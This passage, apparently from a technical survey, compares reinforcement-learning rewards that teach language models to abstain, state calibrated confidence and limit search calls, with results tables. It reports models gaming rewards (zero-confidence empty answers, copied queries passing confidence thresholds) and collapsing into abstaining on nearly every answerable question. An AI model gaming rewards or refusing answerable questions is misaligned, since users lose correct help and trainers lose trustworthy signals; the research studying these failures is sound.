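| Prompting | 54.1 / 37.7 | 53.1 / 32.1 | 46.5 / 38.6 | 61.4 / 22.7 |
| SFT | 58.9 / 41.1 | 75.2 / 24.8 | 59.1 / 40.9 | 78.7 / 21.3 |
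| RFT | 53.5 / 37.7 | 56.8 / 31.7 | 30.2 / 41.1 | 48.4 / 23.8 |
| R-Tuning | 48.8 / 40.1 | 33.5 / 19.9 | 35.6 / 37.7 | 11.3 / 9.8 |
| RLHF | 49.6 / 42.9 | 57.8 / 20.7 | 45.6 / 41.8 | 62.5 / 21.8 |
| RLKF | 35.4 / 37.0 | 34.7 / 24.9 | 18.7 / 31.3 | 39.1 / 16.5 |
| Binary reward | 47.7 / 52.2 | 63.3 / 36.7 | 50.1 / 47.9 | 70.6 / 28.6 |
| TruthRL | 18.8 / 44.4 | 20.5 / 31.0 | 14.6 / 37.6 | 12.9 / 18.6 |

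In the most quoted result, for Llama on CRAG with retrieval, the three-valued reward reduced wrong answers from 43.5% with prompting to 19.4% and raised correct answers from 48.8% to 56.6%. Comparing it with the binary reward is fairer, because both models then had the same kind of training. Averaged over the four benchmarks with retrieval, the three-valued reward lowered Llama's accuracy by 7.8 points (44.4% instead of 52.2%) and its wrong answers by 28.9 points (18.8% instead of 47.7%). The model gave almost four fewer wrong answers for each correct answer lost, which is worthwhile for most purposes.

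Wei and colleagues rank methods by a truthfulness score, the share of correct answers minus the share of wrong ones. This is the average reward that TruthRL trains for, which gives it an advantage over methods trained for something else. TruthRL kept its lead on CRAG when they counted each abstention as plus or minus half a point, and when they used two other judge models. Its reward also reduced hallucination in models from 3 to 70 billion parameters.

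Llama still answers too often on MuSiQue, whose questions are harder than those it trained on. A model that keeps to the threshold, answering only when it is more likely right than wrong, should have a positive score, but Llama scored −0.9 with retrieval and −7.7 without. Without retrieval, it answered 16.0% of questions incorrectly and 8.2% correctly.

On CRAG questions that almost no method could answer, it did much better, abstaining on 84.5% and answering the other 15.5% wrongly. On comparison questions, where a model can easily guess one of two named options, wrong answers fell from 39.8% to 16.5%, although it abstained on only 14.6%. Much of that improvement must therefore come from better answers.

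Several variants did no better than the plain reward:

- A *knowledge-enhanced* version gives +1 for abstaining on questions that the model failed in all 256 samples. Added to the binary reward, it cut wrong answers from 47.7% to 38.3%. Added to the three-valued reward, it changed them from 18.8% to 18.9% and lowered truthfulness from 25.6 to 23.2. Wei and colleagues blame the labels, which are fixed before training and go out of date as the model learns.
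- Three versions added a score for the quality of the reasoning. Truthfulness on CRAG was 37.2 without the score and between 35.6 and 37.0 with it. In one of them the reward is the outcome multiplied by one plus the reasoning score, which has the odd effect of doubling the penalty for a wrong answer that follows good reasoning.
- Changing the abstention reward to −0.5 or +0.5 moves the threshold to 0.25 or 0.75. Abstentions on CRAG went from 24.0% to 15.4% and 33.7%, and wrong answers from 19.4% to 26.9% and 15.8%. Zero gave the best truthfulness score, but that score itself counts an abstention as zero, so this says little about which setting a cautious user should want.

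### Better abstaining or better answering?

A model can lower its hallucination rate by answering fewer questions, even if it skips them at random. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Strong yet Controllable LLM Abstention without Learning to Abstain*, therefore compared TruthRL with a simple alternative at the same share of questions answered. The alternative uses the original model without further training and withholds the answers that an external confidence measure scores lowest.

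Across three models and three question sets, 84.3% of the questions that TruthRL declined were ones the original model had got wrong. The figure was 84.6% for a filter using the best confidence measure, which samples several answers and checks whether they agree in meaning. TruthRL made fewer errors than the filter because its training also corrected some wrong answers, a net gain of about 5% of the questions answered. On this evidence, the reward teaches a model to abstain about as well as a good filter would, and its advantage comes from the ordinary benefit of training on questions with known answers.

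Zhang and colleagues then combined the two, training with a right-or-wrong reward and filtering afterwards. When both methods answered the same share of questions, the combination's error rate was on average 1.5 points lower than TruthRL's, although it did better in only 17 of 27 comparisons. The combination needs a separate confidence estimator whenever the model is in use, but the model's owner can change how cautious it is without retraining.

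They also report that changing TruthRL's abstention reward hardly changed how often the model answered. But *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) reports that this reward directly controls the balance between accuracy and hallucination, and Wei and colleagues' own figures show the share of CRAG questions answered moving from about 85% to 66%. The results may disagree because the size of the reward matters only in groups with all three outcomes, which are rare and whose number depends on the model and the questions.

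### When the model stops answering

A model can also fail in the opposite way, by abstaining from questions it could answer. *To Answer or to Abstain* gives an extreme example with a search agent built on Qwen2.5-7B. Correct answers earned 1, wrong answers 0 and abstentions 0.05. By the threshold formula, the agent should have answered whenever it had more than a 5% chance of being right. After training, it abstained on 99.9% of the questions and got none right. When abstentions earned 0 instead, it abstained on 1.7% and got 49.3% right.

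Normalizing rewards within each group can explain much of the drift towards abstaining. In a group with only wrong answers and abstentions, a gap of 0.05 between their rewards produces the same advantages as a gap of 1. An untrained search agent fails often, so it produces many such groups, and each one pushes it towards abstaining. Abstaining is also easier to learn than a multi-step search, and learning stops once every rollout abstains.

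*KARL* calls this the "abstention trap" and reproduces it with TruthRL's reward on Natural Questions, without retrieval or written reasoning. Among the groups that affect abstention, the most common contained only wrong answers and abstentions. In the worst run, which used batches of 64, a Llama model soon abstained on every question. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) warns that TruthRL's gains can't be compared directly with results from other set-ups, because its data, training settings and answer-checking differ.

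Che and colleagues show that training on hard questions can make a model stop answering easy ones too. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on a mixture of questions in which answering everything loses points on average. They tracked 500 questions that the model answered correctly 94–97% of the time when forced to answer. The median probability that it would choose to answer them fell from 1.000 to at most 0.008 within ten training steps. When the hard questions in the mixture no longer contributed to the reward signal, the median stayed at 1.000. The experiment didn't use GRPO's division by the standard deviation, so this normalization can't be the only cause of collapse.

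The KL term, which is meant to keep the model near its starting point, didn't keep the model answering. As answers become rare, the term's effect on the decision to answer weakens at the same rate as the reward's. The problem doesn't show up in the training curve either, because the average reward rises from a negative number towards zero as the model stops answering. In a single run, a 7-billion-parameter model started answering again, but only after more than 6,000 steps.

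A model that starts with more correct answers than wrong ones is in less danger, which fits the difference between the two sets of experiments. With retrieval on CRAG, TruthRL's Llama model started at 48.8% correct and 43.5% wrong, whereas the Llama model in *KARL* started at 38.7% correct and 55.3% wrong. Che and colleagues likewise suggest that retrieval protected TruthRL. They recommend leaving abstention out of training and having the model report its confidence, an approach related to *CalibraRL* (2026) and other methods that include confidence in the reward.

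Strict grading can also lead a model to abstain almost every time. When Wei and colleagues replaced the judge model with a rule-based check, wrong answers on CRAG fell to 3.6%, but the truthfulness score fell to −3.6, which means that no answers were correct. A check that rejects correct answers for their wording makes success seem less likely, which weakens the incentive to answer. Adding a penalty for errors to the exact-match reward common in search experiments carries the same risk.

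A lenient judge causes a different problem by encouraging vague replies. This happened in *KARL* when a judge model had to sort responses into correct, wrong and abstaining. A vague reply could pass as correct if it happened to contain the answer and as an abstention if it didn't. *KARL* therefore uses text matching first to detect phrases such as "I don't know" and sends only the other responses to the judge.

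### Adjusting the reward to what the model knows

KARL sets the abstention reward separately for each question's group of eight rollouts. If at least one rollout is correct, it treats the question as inside the model's knowledge boundary, and correct answers get +1 while wrong answers and abstentions both get −1. If none is correct, abstentions get +1 and wrong answers get −1. This estimate of the boundary uses the rollouts that GRPO samples anyway, so it needs no extra sampling and updates as the model learns. *REIN* (2026) uses the same test and also penalizes unnecessary abstention.

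In the Curious group, A and B are correct, so C and D both get −1. The advantages are +1, +1, −1 and −1, the same as under the outcome reward. KARL rewards an abstention differently from a wrong answer only when no response in the group is correct.

As a result, it discourages guessing much less than the three-valued reward does. Suppose each of the eight rollouts has probability $p$ of being right if it answers, and seven of them answer. Abstaining earns the eighth +1 only if all seven are wrong, so, ignoring normalization, answering has the higher expected reward if $p > (1-p)^7$. The threshold is then about 0.20 instead of 0.50, though it returns to 0.50 when the other seven all abstain.

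The new reward alone did not avoid the trap, because groups without a correct answer still favor abstaining. KARL therefore trains in two stages. In the first, half of the questions use a plain outcome reward, under which groups with only wrong answers and abstentions have no effect on training. The other half use the new reward so that the model doesn't forget how to abstain. In the second stage, all questions use the new reward, which turns persistent errors into abstentions. The table shows the percentages on Natural Questions.

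| Training | Llama3.1-8B: correct / abstained / wrong | Qwen2.5-7B: correct / abstained / wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 38.7 / 6.0 / 55.3 | 23.0 / 32.5 / 44.5 |
| Outcome reward | 56.3 / 0.0 / 43.7 | 37.0 / 0.0 / 63.0 |
| Three-valued reward | 34.9 / 53.6 / 11.5 | 11.9 / 83.0 / 5.1 |
| KARL | 42.7 / 40.6 / 16.7 | 26.3 / 49.5 / 24.2 |

KARL keeps more correct answers than the three-valued reward, but also more wrong ones. For Qwen on one test set, it adds 14.4 points of correct answers and 19.1 points of wrong answers, which is a worse result if an error counts as much as a correct answer. The paper's reliability score, which tends to favor models that answer more, still rises from 26.0 to 51.3. On the other three test sets with Qwen, and on all four with Llama, KARL also leads on correct minus wrong answers. The gain is largest for Llama on biomedical questions, where it got 57.7% right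 and 9.5% wrong, compared with 39.0% and 4.0% for the three-valued reward.

The method's results depend on its training settings. When the whole first stage used the outcome reward, the model stopped abstaining and never resumed, because training can't reinforce a response that no rollout contains. Without the outcome reward in the first stage, Llama's accuracy fell to 36.0%. With four rollouts per group instead of eight, many answerable questions looked unanswerable, and accuracy fell to 32.2%. After training on questions it already answered about 90% of the time, the model abstained 0.5% of the time and answered wrongly 51.0% of the time.

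Pan and colleagues keep the three-valued reward and adjust only the advantage of abstentions, after normalization. They add $1 - 2\hat p$ to that advantage, where $\hat p$ is the share of correct answers among the rollouts that answered. In the Curious group $\hat p$ is two thirds, so D's advantage drops from −0.30 to −0.63 and the others stay the same. Applying the same adjustment to the reward instead weakens the signal from rare correct answers on hard questions, and accuracy fell by 0.76 points when they tried it.

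The method's benefit is small. In a single training run, it beat the plain three-valued reward on 17 of 31 test sets. It guards against needless abstention on easy questions but not against the trap, because it strengthens the push to abstain in groups with no correct answer.

For search agents, *To Answer or to Abstain* sets the abstention reward for each question to $1 - p^{\gamma}$, where $p$ is the success rate on that question of an agent trained earlier without abstention, and $\gamma$ is a "courage" factor between 0 and 1. With $\gamma = 1$, answering has the higher expected reward when $p$ is above one half. With $\gamma = 0.2$, the best setting, that threshold falls to about one quarter. A further term lowers the abstention reward whenever a batch contains more abstentions than these success rates predict, which directly discourages a collapse into constant abstention.

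Trained from scratch with this reward, the agent abstained on 24.6% of questions and got 45.9% right. For a second agent, which had first learned to search from 5,000 examples produced by a stronger model, accuracy fell only from 55.2% to 52.9%, while the share of its answers that were correct rose from 55.9% to 66.2%. This second agent did not collapse under a fixed reward either. With a fixed 0.2 for abstaining, it abstained on 23.9% of questions and got 48.8% right. With the adaptive reward at $\gamma = 0.25$, it abstained on 22.5% and got 50.9% right. For an agent that can already search, adapting the reward to each question therefore gains about two points of accuracy at a similar rate of abstention.

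## How is a model's confidence used in the reward?

A reward for abstaining treats all wrong answers alike, whether the model was nearly certain or picked one of two names at random. Including the model's confidence in the reward lets training distinguish these cases. Confidence can also be useful after training, because a user who sees "60% sure" can decide whether that is good enough.

### Four ways to measure confidence

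Training methods obtain a confidence figure from one of four sources:

- *Token probabilities.* The model assigns a probability to every token it writes, and the method takes the lowest or the average of them. This costs almost nothing, but it measures how predictable the wording is as well as how likely the answer is to be right.
- *A stated number.* The prompt tells the model to write down its confidence along with its answer. A user can read this number directly, but without suitable training it is often close to 100% whatever the question.
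- *Agreement.* The method samples several responses to one question and checks how far they agree. A model that repeats the same false belief every time comes out as fully confident.
- *Probes of a partial answer.* The method cuts the reasoning off partway and makes the model answer at once. This shows how early the model arrives at its answer, but takes many extra generations.

A reward can favor high confidence or calibrated confidence. If a model gets 60% of a certain kind of question right, rewarding high confidence pushes its confidence on those questions towards 100%, while rewarding calibration pushes it towards 60%.

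### Rewarding confident searches

Wu and colleagues' method, β-GRPO, rewards high confidence. They find the least likely token in a rollout's search queries, including the tags around them, and use its probability as the rollout's confidence. A rollout that searches earns 1 only if its answer is correct and this probability is above a threshold β, which they set at 0.4. A rollout that doesn't search earns 1 if its answer is correct. All others earn 0.

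They chose this measure after sampling five responses per question from four 3-billion-parameter versions of Search-R1. On four multi-hop benchmarks, the responses with more confident queries were more accurate in 10 of 16 comparisons and equally accurate in the other six.

In the Curious group, if the model gave one word of B's second query a probability of 0.3, B would earn 0 despite its correct answer. A's advantage would become +1.73 and the other three rollouts would get −0.58 each, so training would treat B the same as the wrong guess. Every query adds tokens that could fall below the threshold, so rollouts with several searches are more likely to lose their reward this way, and the rule acts partly as an indirect penalty on searching.

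When Wu and colleagues trained a model from scratch with this reward, it did not learn to search effectively. This is probably because a model new to searching generates queries with low confidence, so its few correct rollouts often get no reward. They therefore continued training a 3-billion-parameter Search-R1 model, with either the ordinary reward or their own. Average EM was 0.309 with the ordinary reward and 0.344 with β-GRPO, which did better on all seven benchmarks. Thresholds of 0.2 and 0.6 gave 0.341 and 0.336, so the exact value matters little.

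The method reduced under-search (errors in steps without a search) from 42.04% to 34.71%, but over-search (needless searches) only from 21.10% to 19.89%.

A query can score high confidence without being well chosen. In one example, the question asks which country the football club Sul America Esporte Clube is in, and the query that scores 0.99 repeats the question word for word. Copied words are easy to predict, so the model can easily pass the threshold by copying. β-GRPO also gives wrong answers a reward of 0 whether confidence is high or low, so it does not directly discourage guessing.

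### Why a squared-error term works

To discourage misplaced confidence, the reward has to compare confidence with the outcome. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, have the model state a confidence $q$ between 0 and 1, and subtract a squared error, the Brier score, from the outcome reward:

$$R = c - (q - c)^2$$

Here $c$ is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. At full confidence, a correct answer gets a reward of 1 and a wrong one gets −1. At zero confidence, both get 0.

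If the answer has probability $p$ of being right, the expected reward is

$$p - p(1-q)^2 - (1-p)q^2 = 2pq - q^2 = p^2 - (q-p)^2$$

For any given $p$, the expected reward is highest when $q = p$, so the model does best to state the true probability that its answer is correct. The expected reward is then $p^2$, so answers that are more likely to be correct also get a higher reward on average. The designer doesn't have to fix an error penalty before training, because users can set their own threshold on the stated confidence.

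Suppose the rollouts in the Curious group state the confidences in the table, and D's abstention counts as a wrong answer with zero confidence. The last column shows each reward minus the group mean, without dividing by the standard deviation, as Damani and colleagues do.

| Rollout | Stated confidence | Reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, correct, one search | 90% | 0.99 | +0.72 |
| B, correct, three searches | 70% | 0.91 | +0.64 |
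| C, wrong guess | 90% | −0.81 | −1.08 |
| D, "I don't know" | 0% | 0.00 | −0.27 |

The confident wrong guess now ranks well below the abstention. A made fewer searches than B, but it ranks higher only because it stated a higher confidence.

The reward needs the correctness term in addition to the Brier score, because under the Brier score alone a deliberately wrong answer with zero confidence earns the maximum. When Damani and colleagues used only the Brier score to train a model already trained for accuracy, it soon gave empty or trivial answers with zero confidence and got nothing right. When they applied the same reward only to the tokens that discuss and state the confidence, accuracy held at 62.0%.

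Other scoring rules also favor stating the true probability, but they don't all combine safely with a reward for correctness. The logarithmic score, for example, penalizes confident errors without limit. If an answer is correct with probability $p$ and the model reports $p$ as its confidence, adding this score to the correctness term gives an expected reward of $p + p\ln p + (1-p)\ln(1-p)$. This is negative for $p$ below about 0.65, so the model would do better to give a deliberately wrong answer with zero confidence, which receives a reward of 0.

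Damani and colleagues confirmed this in a toy task where the model had to predict the next draw from five options after seeing at most five earlier draws. With the logarithmic score, the model almost always gave an invalid answer with zero confidence, while with the Brier score it predicted 34.4% of the draws correctly. On HotpotQA, the logarithmic version did not collapse in this way, and its accuracy was only 2.6 points below the Brier version's.

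### What the Brier reward achieved

The main experiment used a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model and 20,000 HotpotQA questions, each with eight paragraphs. A third of the questions came with both paragraphs needed for the answer, a third with one and a third with neither. Low confidence was therefore often justified, but the model did not run its own searches.

The table uses two measures of how well confidence tracks correctness. Expected calibration error (ECE) is the average gap between confidence and accuracy across ten confidence bands, weighted by the number of answers in each band. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer has a higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, so 0.5 means that confidence doesn't help distinguish correct answers from wrong ones. The classifier is a second model trained to predict whether the first model's answers are correct.

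| Method | HotpotQA: accuracy / ECE / AUROC | Six other test sets: accuracy / ECE / AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 39.7% / 0.53 / 0.54 | 53.3% / 0.40 / 0.54 |
| Outcome reward | 63.0% / 0.37 / 0.50 | 53.9% / 0.46 / 0.50 |
| Outcome reward and classifier | 63.0% / 0.07 / 0.66 | 53.9% / 0.24 / 0.58 |
| Brier reward | 62.1% / 0.03 / 0.69 | 56.2% / 0.21 / 0.68 |

The Brier reward lowered accuracy on HotpotQA by about one point and removed most of the calibration error. The model trained with an outcome reward stated at least 90% confidence on almost every question, so its confidence didn't separate right answers from wrong ones. The improvement carried over to other test sets, but the calibration error there was still large, at 0.21. The model trained with the Brier reward also sometimes gave high confidence to several answers that contradict one another.

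A model can also get a low ECE by luck. On a common-sense test where every method got about 90% right, the model that always states 85–100% confidence looked well calibrated, so AUROC is a useful second check.

Damani and colleagues also had the model write an analysis of its own doubts before stating its confidence. Adding this analysis to the outcome-trained model lowered its HotpotQA error only from 0.37 to 0.34, and leaving it out of the Brier-trained model raised the error from 0.03 to 0.09, so the reward accounts for most of the gain. The size of the gain varies by model. Replacing the outcome reward with the Brier reward lowered the error from 0.38 to 0.09 for OLMo-2 with 7 billion parameters, but only from 0.36 to 0.23 for Qwen3-8B.

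### Does dividing by the standard deviation break calibration?

Damani and colleagues' decision not to divide by the group's standard deviation may have been important. Bereket and Leskovec (2025) found in *Uncalibrated Reasoning* that this division makes models severely overconfident when they predict chance events.

Dividing rewards by the group's standard deviation can favor overconfidence even when the Brier score correctly penalizes it on average. For example, two rollouts predict an event that happens 70% of the time, and one states 70% while the other states 90%. If the event happens, the 90% forecast scores better by 0.08. If it doesn't, the 70% forecast scores better by 0.32. The 90% forecast therefore does worse by 0.04 on average. But in a group of two, subtracting the mean and dividing by the standard deviation turns any difference into advantages of +1 and −1. The 90% forecast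 scores higher 70% of the time, so its average advantage is +0.4. A 99% forecast would likewise have a higher average advantage than a 90% forecast if the two were compared.

Larger groups show the same effect in a less extreme form. Once most forecasts are high, their rewards are close together when the event happens and far apart when it doesn't. Dividing by the spread of the rewards therefore enlarges the small gains from bolder forecasts and shrinks the large losses.

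Bereket and Leskovec first tested how GRPO's division by the spread of a group's rewards affects calibration, using simulated questions with known probabilities. With the division, GRPO pushed every forecast to 1% or 99%, and the calibration error was 0.239, compared with 0.002 without it. They then trained Qwen3-4B to predict whether reducing a gene's activity would strongly affect a cell. The error was 0.292 with the division and 0.036 without it. PPO, which does not use this division, reached 0.038. Accuracy was almost the same in all cases, so the problem could not be detected from accuracy alone.

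Bereket and Leskovec trained with a logarithmic reward. For the Brier score they only calculated the advantages, which showed the same bias. In their experiments all rollouts for a question share one random outcome, whereas in question answering the rollouts can give different answers. When some of those answers are right and some are wrong, most of the spread in rewards comes from correctness, and the bias should be weaker. But when all rollouts give the same answer, they share one outcome. If a model is right on 70% of such questions, 70% of the groups push its confidence up and 30% push it down with equal force. The bias should therefore appear there too, although Bereket and Leskovec did not test it.

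### Search raises confidence in wrong answers

Tools affect a model's confidence even before a reward does. In *The Confidence Dichotomy*, Xuan, Zeng and colleagues (2026) compared three versions of Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct: one without tools, one prompted to use them, and one trained to use them through reinforcement learning. The tool was a search engine for factual questions and a Python interpreter for mathematics. To avoid comparing easy questions with hard ones, they averaged each version's stated confidence only on questions that all three got wrong.

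| Test set | Tool | No tools | Prompted tool use | Trained tool use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | Search | 0.879 | 0.901 | 0.948 |
| HotpotQA | Search | 0.859 | 0.911 | 0.967 |
| AIME 2024 | Code | 0.968 | 0.915 | 0.868 |
| AIME 2025 | Code | 0.968 | 0.904 | 0.879 |
| MATH-500 | Code | 0.971 | 0.913 | 0.890 |

Confidence in wrong answers rose with search and fell with code, and the differences between no tools and trained tool use were statistically significant. Xuan and colleagues suggest that the two tools differ because an interpreter reports an error when a program fails, whereas a search engine nearly always returns something. The model may then assume it has found the answer because the search returned passages.

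This explanation is plausible, but the experiment can't separate the effect of the tool from that of the subject. The model used search only for factual questions and code only for mathematics, where it was more confident even before it had a tool. "Lower" is also relative, since a model that is 87% sure of its wrong answers is still badly overconfident.

Xuan and colleagues trained agents in the Search-R1 set-up to state a confidence, and compared several rewards. The plain Brier reward gives agents that often fail little incentive to attempt a correct answer. If an attempt has a 10% chance of success and the agent reports that confidence accurately, its average reward is 0.01, while a deliberately wrong answer with zero confidence gets 0. One solution is to multiply the squared-error penalty by a weight $\lambda$ below 1. With $\lambda = 1/3$, the average reward for the same attempt rises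 to 0.07.

Their own proposal, the margin-separated calibration reward, gives

$$R = \begin{cases} 1 + \beta_1\left(1-(1-q)^2\right) & \text{if the answer is correct} \\ -\beta_2\, q^2 & \text{if it is wrong} \end{cases}$$

Every correct answer therefore earns at least 1 and no wrong answer earns more than 0. However, if $\beta_1$ and $\beta_2$ both equal some $\beta$, this is the weighted Brier reward with $\lambda = \beta/(1+\beta)$, multiplied by $1+\beta$. GRPO's normalization removes this factor, so $\beta = 1/2$ would give the same training signal as $\lambda = 1/3$, apart from the separate penalty for badly formatted responses. If the two weights differ, stating a confidence of $p$ no longer maximizes the expected reward. For example, if $\beta_2$ is twice $\beta_1$, a model with a 50% chance of being correct maximizes its expected reward by stating 33%.

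The table gives accuracy in percent, then ECE. None of the models trained on SimpleQA-verified, a set of 1,000 factual questions.

| Model | Reward | Natural Questions | HotpotQA | SimpleQA-verified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | Outcome | 43.1 / 0.528 | 27.4 / 0.699 | 34.8 / 0.610 |
| | Brier, λ = 1 | 22.3 / 0.091 | 24.3 / 0.148 | 21.2 / 0.027 |
| | Brier, λ = 1/3 | 44.5 / 0.307 | 28.5 / 0.329 | 35.8 / 0.203 |
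| | Margin-separated | 45.5 / 0.303 | 29.2 / 0.286 | 36.6 / 0.192 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Outcome | 61.1 / 0.363 | 54.8 / 0.424 | 40.7 / 0.441 |
| | Brier, λ = 1 | 65.2 / 0.221 | 48.7 / 0.330 | 24.4 / 0.050 |
| | Brier, λ = 1/3 | 67.7 / 0.281 | 52.8 / 0.368 | 40.5 / 0.177 |
| | Margin-separated | 69.3 / 0.238 | 56.8 / 0.326 | 40.9 / 0.150 |
| Qwen3-4B | Outcome | 45.7 / 0.452 | 46.6 / 0.408 | 42.2 / 0.287 |
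| | Brier, λ = 1 | 28.5 / 0.115 | 36.6 / 0.184 | 33.1 / 0.036 |
| | Brier, λ = 1/3 | 44.2 / 0.274 | 45.0 / 0.281 | 40.1 / 0.127 |
| | Margin-separated | 45.5 / 0.272 | 45.9 / 0.269 | 41.8 / 0.106 |

The plain Brier reward usually gave the lowest calibration error, but it nearly halved the smallest model's accuracy on Natural Questions, which Xuan and colleagues interpret as reward hacking. The margin-separated reward lowered calibration error in every case and kept accuracy close to or above that of the outcome reward. It also beat the Brier reward with $\lambda = 1/3$ on both measures in every case, though often by very little.

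The remaining errors are much larger than the 0.03 that Damani and colleagues reached on HotpotQA. For the 3-billion and 4-billion-parameter models trained with the margin-separated reward, the ECE and the average squared error are almost identical, for example 0.303 and 0.303 on Natural Questions. This happens when a model states almost only 0% or 100% confidence, because squaring an error of 0 or 1 doesn't change it. These agents seem to have learned to mark answers as good or bad rather than to grade their confidence. One possible cause is the drift to extremes that Bereket and Leskovec found under GRPO's normalization.

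Xuan and colleagues report that the learned behavior carried over to a commercial web-search service, where the agent was better calibrated than the ordinary agent and its accuracy was within one point. They also trained a Python-using agent with the margin-separated reward. Its calibration error fell from 0.151 to 0.057 on MATH-500, but only from 0.692 to 0.573 on the harder problems of AIME 2024. All of these experiments used models with at most 7 billion parameters and questions with short, checkable answers.

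### Combining confidence with abstention

The rewards above have no separate value for "I don't know". *CalibraRL* (2026) starts from the three-valued reward and adjusts it in two ways. An answer earns

$$r_{\text{answer}} = \pm 1 - 0.5\,(q - c)^2$$

with +1 if it is correct and −1 if it is wrong. Here $q$ is the average probability of the response's tokens, so the model does not have to state a number. A wrong answer never earns more than −1, however low its confidence.

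An abstention earns an amount that depends on the other rollouts in its group. The method starts by treating every accuracy between 0 and 1 as equally likely, then updates this belief with the group's correct and wrong answers. If $Q$ is the resulting probability that the model's accuracy on the question is below one half, then

$$r_{\text{abstain}} = 0.5\,(2Q - 1)$$

In the Curious group, two correct answers and one wrong one give $Q = 5/16$, so D's abstention earns −0.19. It would have earned +0.44 if the other three answers had all been wrong. The calculation allows for small samples, so one wrong answer counts for less than seven wrong answers would.

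After normalization, the effect can be small. If the three answers in the Curious group each have an average token probability of 0.9, D's advantage is −0.29, compared with −0.30 under the plain three-valued reward, and the other three advantages are unchanged to two decimal places.

The confidence penalty makes a bigger difference in groups where every answer is wrong. The model learns nothing from these groups under the three-valued reward, whereas *CalibraRL* makes the most confident errors less likely. It also makes the least confident errors more likely, because their rewards are above the group's average.

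The experiments gave every model the same five retrieved passages per question, so they don't test when an agent should search. On average over Natural Questions, TriviaQA and HotpotQA, Qwen2.5-7B gave fewer wrong answers with *CalibraRL* than with TruthRL's reward (19.2% against 22.9%) and more correct ones (40.0% against 38.3%). For Llama3-8B, wrong answers fell from 20.3% to 14.2%, but correct ones fell by about as much, from 42.2% to 36.0%, so that model mainly became more cautious.

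Removing either adjustment lowered accuracy on answered questions by about one percentage point, or slightly more for Llama. Calibration error fell by 30.8% on average compared with the untrained models, but not necessarily because their confidence fell. On Natural Questions, Llama's error fell from 0.318 to 0.193 because it answered fewer questions and got a larger share of them right, 69% compared with 43% before training. If the model was overconfident at all levels, its average confidence must have risen from about 0.75 to 0.88.

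### Changing the advantage instead

Training can also use confidence after GRPO has compared the rollouts. *Understanding and Mitigating Premature Confidence for Better LLM Reasoning* (Gai, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) does this to discourage a model from settling on an answer and then writing reasoning to justify it. The method interrupts each rollout at six evenly spaced points, has the model answer ten times at each, and records the share of correct answers. It multiplies the six shares by 0.5, 0.3, 0.1, −0.1, −0.3 and −0.5, then subtracts a multiple of their sum from the rollout's advantage.

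A rollout whose share climbs steadily from 0 to 1 gets a sum of −0.70, which raises its advantage, while one that has the right answer from the start gets 0. The method therefore rewards progress towards the correct answer in addition to well-placed confidence.

On difficult arithmetic puzzles, accuracy rose from 19.1% to 61.1%, and the share of responses with flawed reasoning fell from 93.5% to 45.5%. When Gai and colleagues applied the adjustment only to correct rollouts, which removes the credit for partial progress in incorrect ones, accuracy still rose by 24 points. None of the experiments used tools. The rule could backfire for a search agent, because it gives no bonus when the agent knows the answer at once, which is when it should skip the search.

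In *Reinforcement Learning with Metacognitive Feedback Elicits Faithful Uncertainty Expression in LLMs*, Liu, Caciularu and colleagues (2026) reward a model for stating a confidence for each sentence that matches how consistently it makes the same claim in other samples. The model then predicts how well its stated confidences match this consistency. If a rollout's match is better than the group's average, the method multiplies the part of its advantage that comes from the match by a factor between 1 and 2, which is larger when the prediction was accurate. Like Damani and colleagues, they leave out the division by the standard deviation.

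Llama3.1-8B scored 0.77 with ordinary reinforcement learning and 0.84 with the extra factor, averaged over ten test sets on a scale where 1 is a perfect match. Qwen3-8B scored 0.51 and 0.83, but this comparison exaggerates the gain because ordinary training had slightly lowered its score from 0.54.

Confidence that matches a model's consistency across samples can still be an unreliable guide to the truth, because a model that repeats the same false claim in every sample should, by this standard, state it with full confidence. Liu and colleagues therefore add separate reward terms for accuracy and for calibration against the correct answers. Even so, for the Llama model, the squared error between consistency and correctness was higher with the extra factor (0.26) than without it (0.20).

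## How can a correct answer with fewer tool calls be made to earn more?

None of the rewards described so far directly favors rollout A, which answers the Curious question with one search, over rollout B, which uses three. Favoring A requires a reward for correct answers that falls as the number of calls rises. The hard part is deciding how many calls a question needs, because penalizing every search also discourages the necessary ones.

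### How OTC-PO scores a rollout

Wang and colleagues call their method Optimal Tool Call-controlled Policy Optimization, or OTC-PO. Its GRPO version works in three steps:

1. For each question, it records $n$, the fewest calls in any correct rollout so far, as the target.
2. For a correct rollout with $m$ calls, it computes a coefficient from $m$ and $n$.
3. It multiplies the correctness reward, which is 1 or 0, by this coefficient.

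If $n$ is at least 1, the coefficient is

$$r_{\text{tool}} = \sin\left(\frac{f\,\pi}{2n}\right), \qquad f = \frac{2nm}{m+n}$$

Substituting $f$ turns this into $\sin\left(\pi m/(m+n)\right)$, which depends only on the ratio of $m$ to $n$. The coefficient is 1 when $m = n$, about 0.87 when $m = 2n$ and about 0.71 when $m = 3n$. The sine would also fall if $m$ were below $n$, but this never happens because $n$ is updated whenever a correct rollout uses fewer calls.

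If $n$ is 0, the sine formula would divide by zero, and the method uses a cosine:

$$r_{\text{tool}} = \cos\left(\frac{m\,\pi}{2m+c}\right)$$

Here $c$ is the maximum number of calls allowed per rollout, which Wang and colleagues set at 4 for search and 3 for code. The table gives the coefficient for search.

| Fewest calls so far | 0 calls | 1 call | 2 calls | 3 calls | 4 calls |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
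| $n = 0$ | 1.00 | 0.87 | 0.71 | 0.59 | 0.50 |
| $n = 1$ | – | 1.00 | 0.87 | 0.71 | 0.59 |
| $n = 2$ | – | – | 1.00 | 0.95 | 0.87 |

A correct answer keeps at least half its reward no matter how many of the permitted calls it uses. Surplus calls also reduce the reward less on questions that need more searching. One surplus call lowers it by 13% when one call is enough, but by only 5% when the question needs two.

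In the Curious group, $n$ is 1, so the rewards for A, B, C and D are 1, 0.71, 0 and 0. The advantages become about +1.31, +0.64, −0.97 and −0.97. Training still reinforces B for its correct answer, but now reinforces A about twice as strongly. C and D remain tied, so the new reward does not favor an honest "I don't know" over a false answer.

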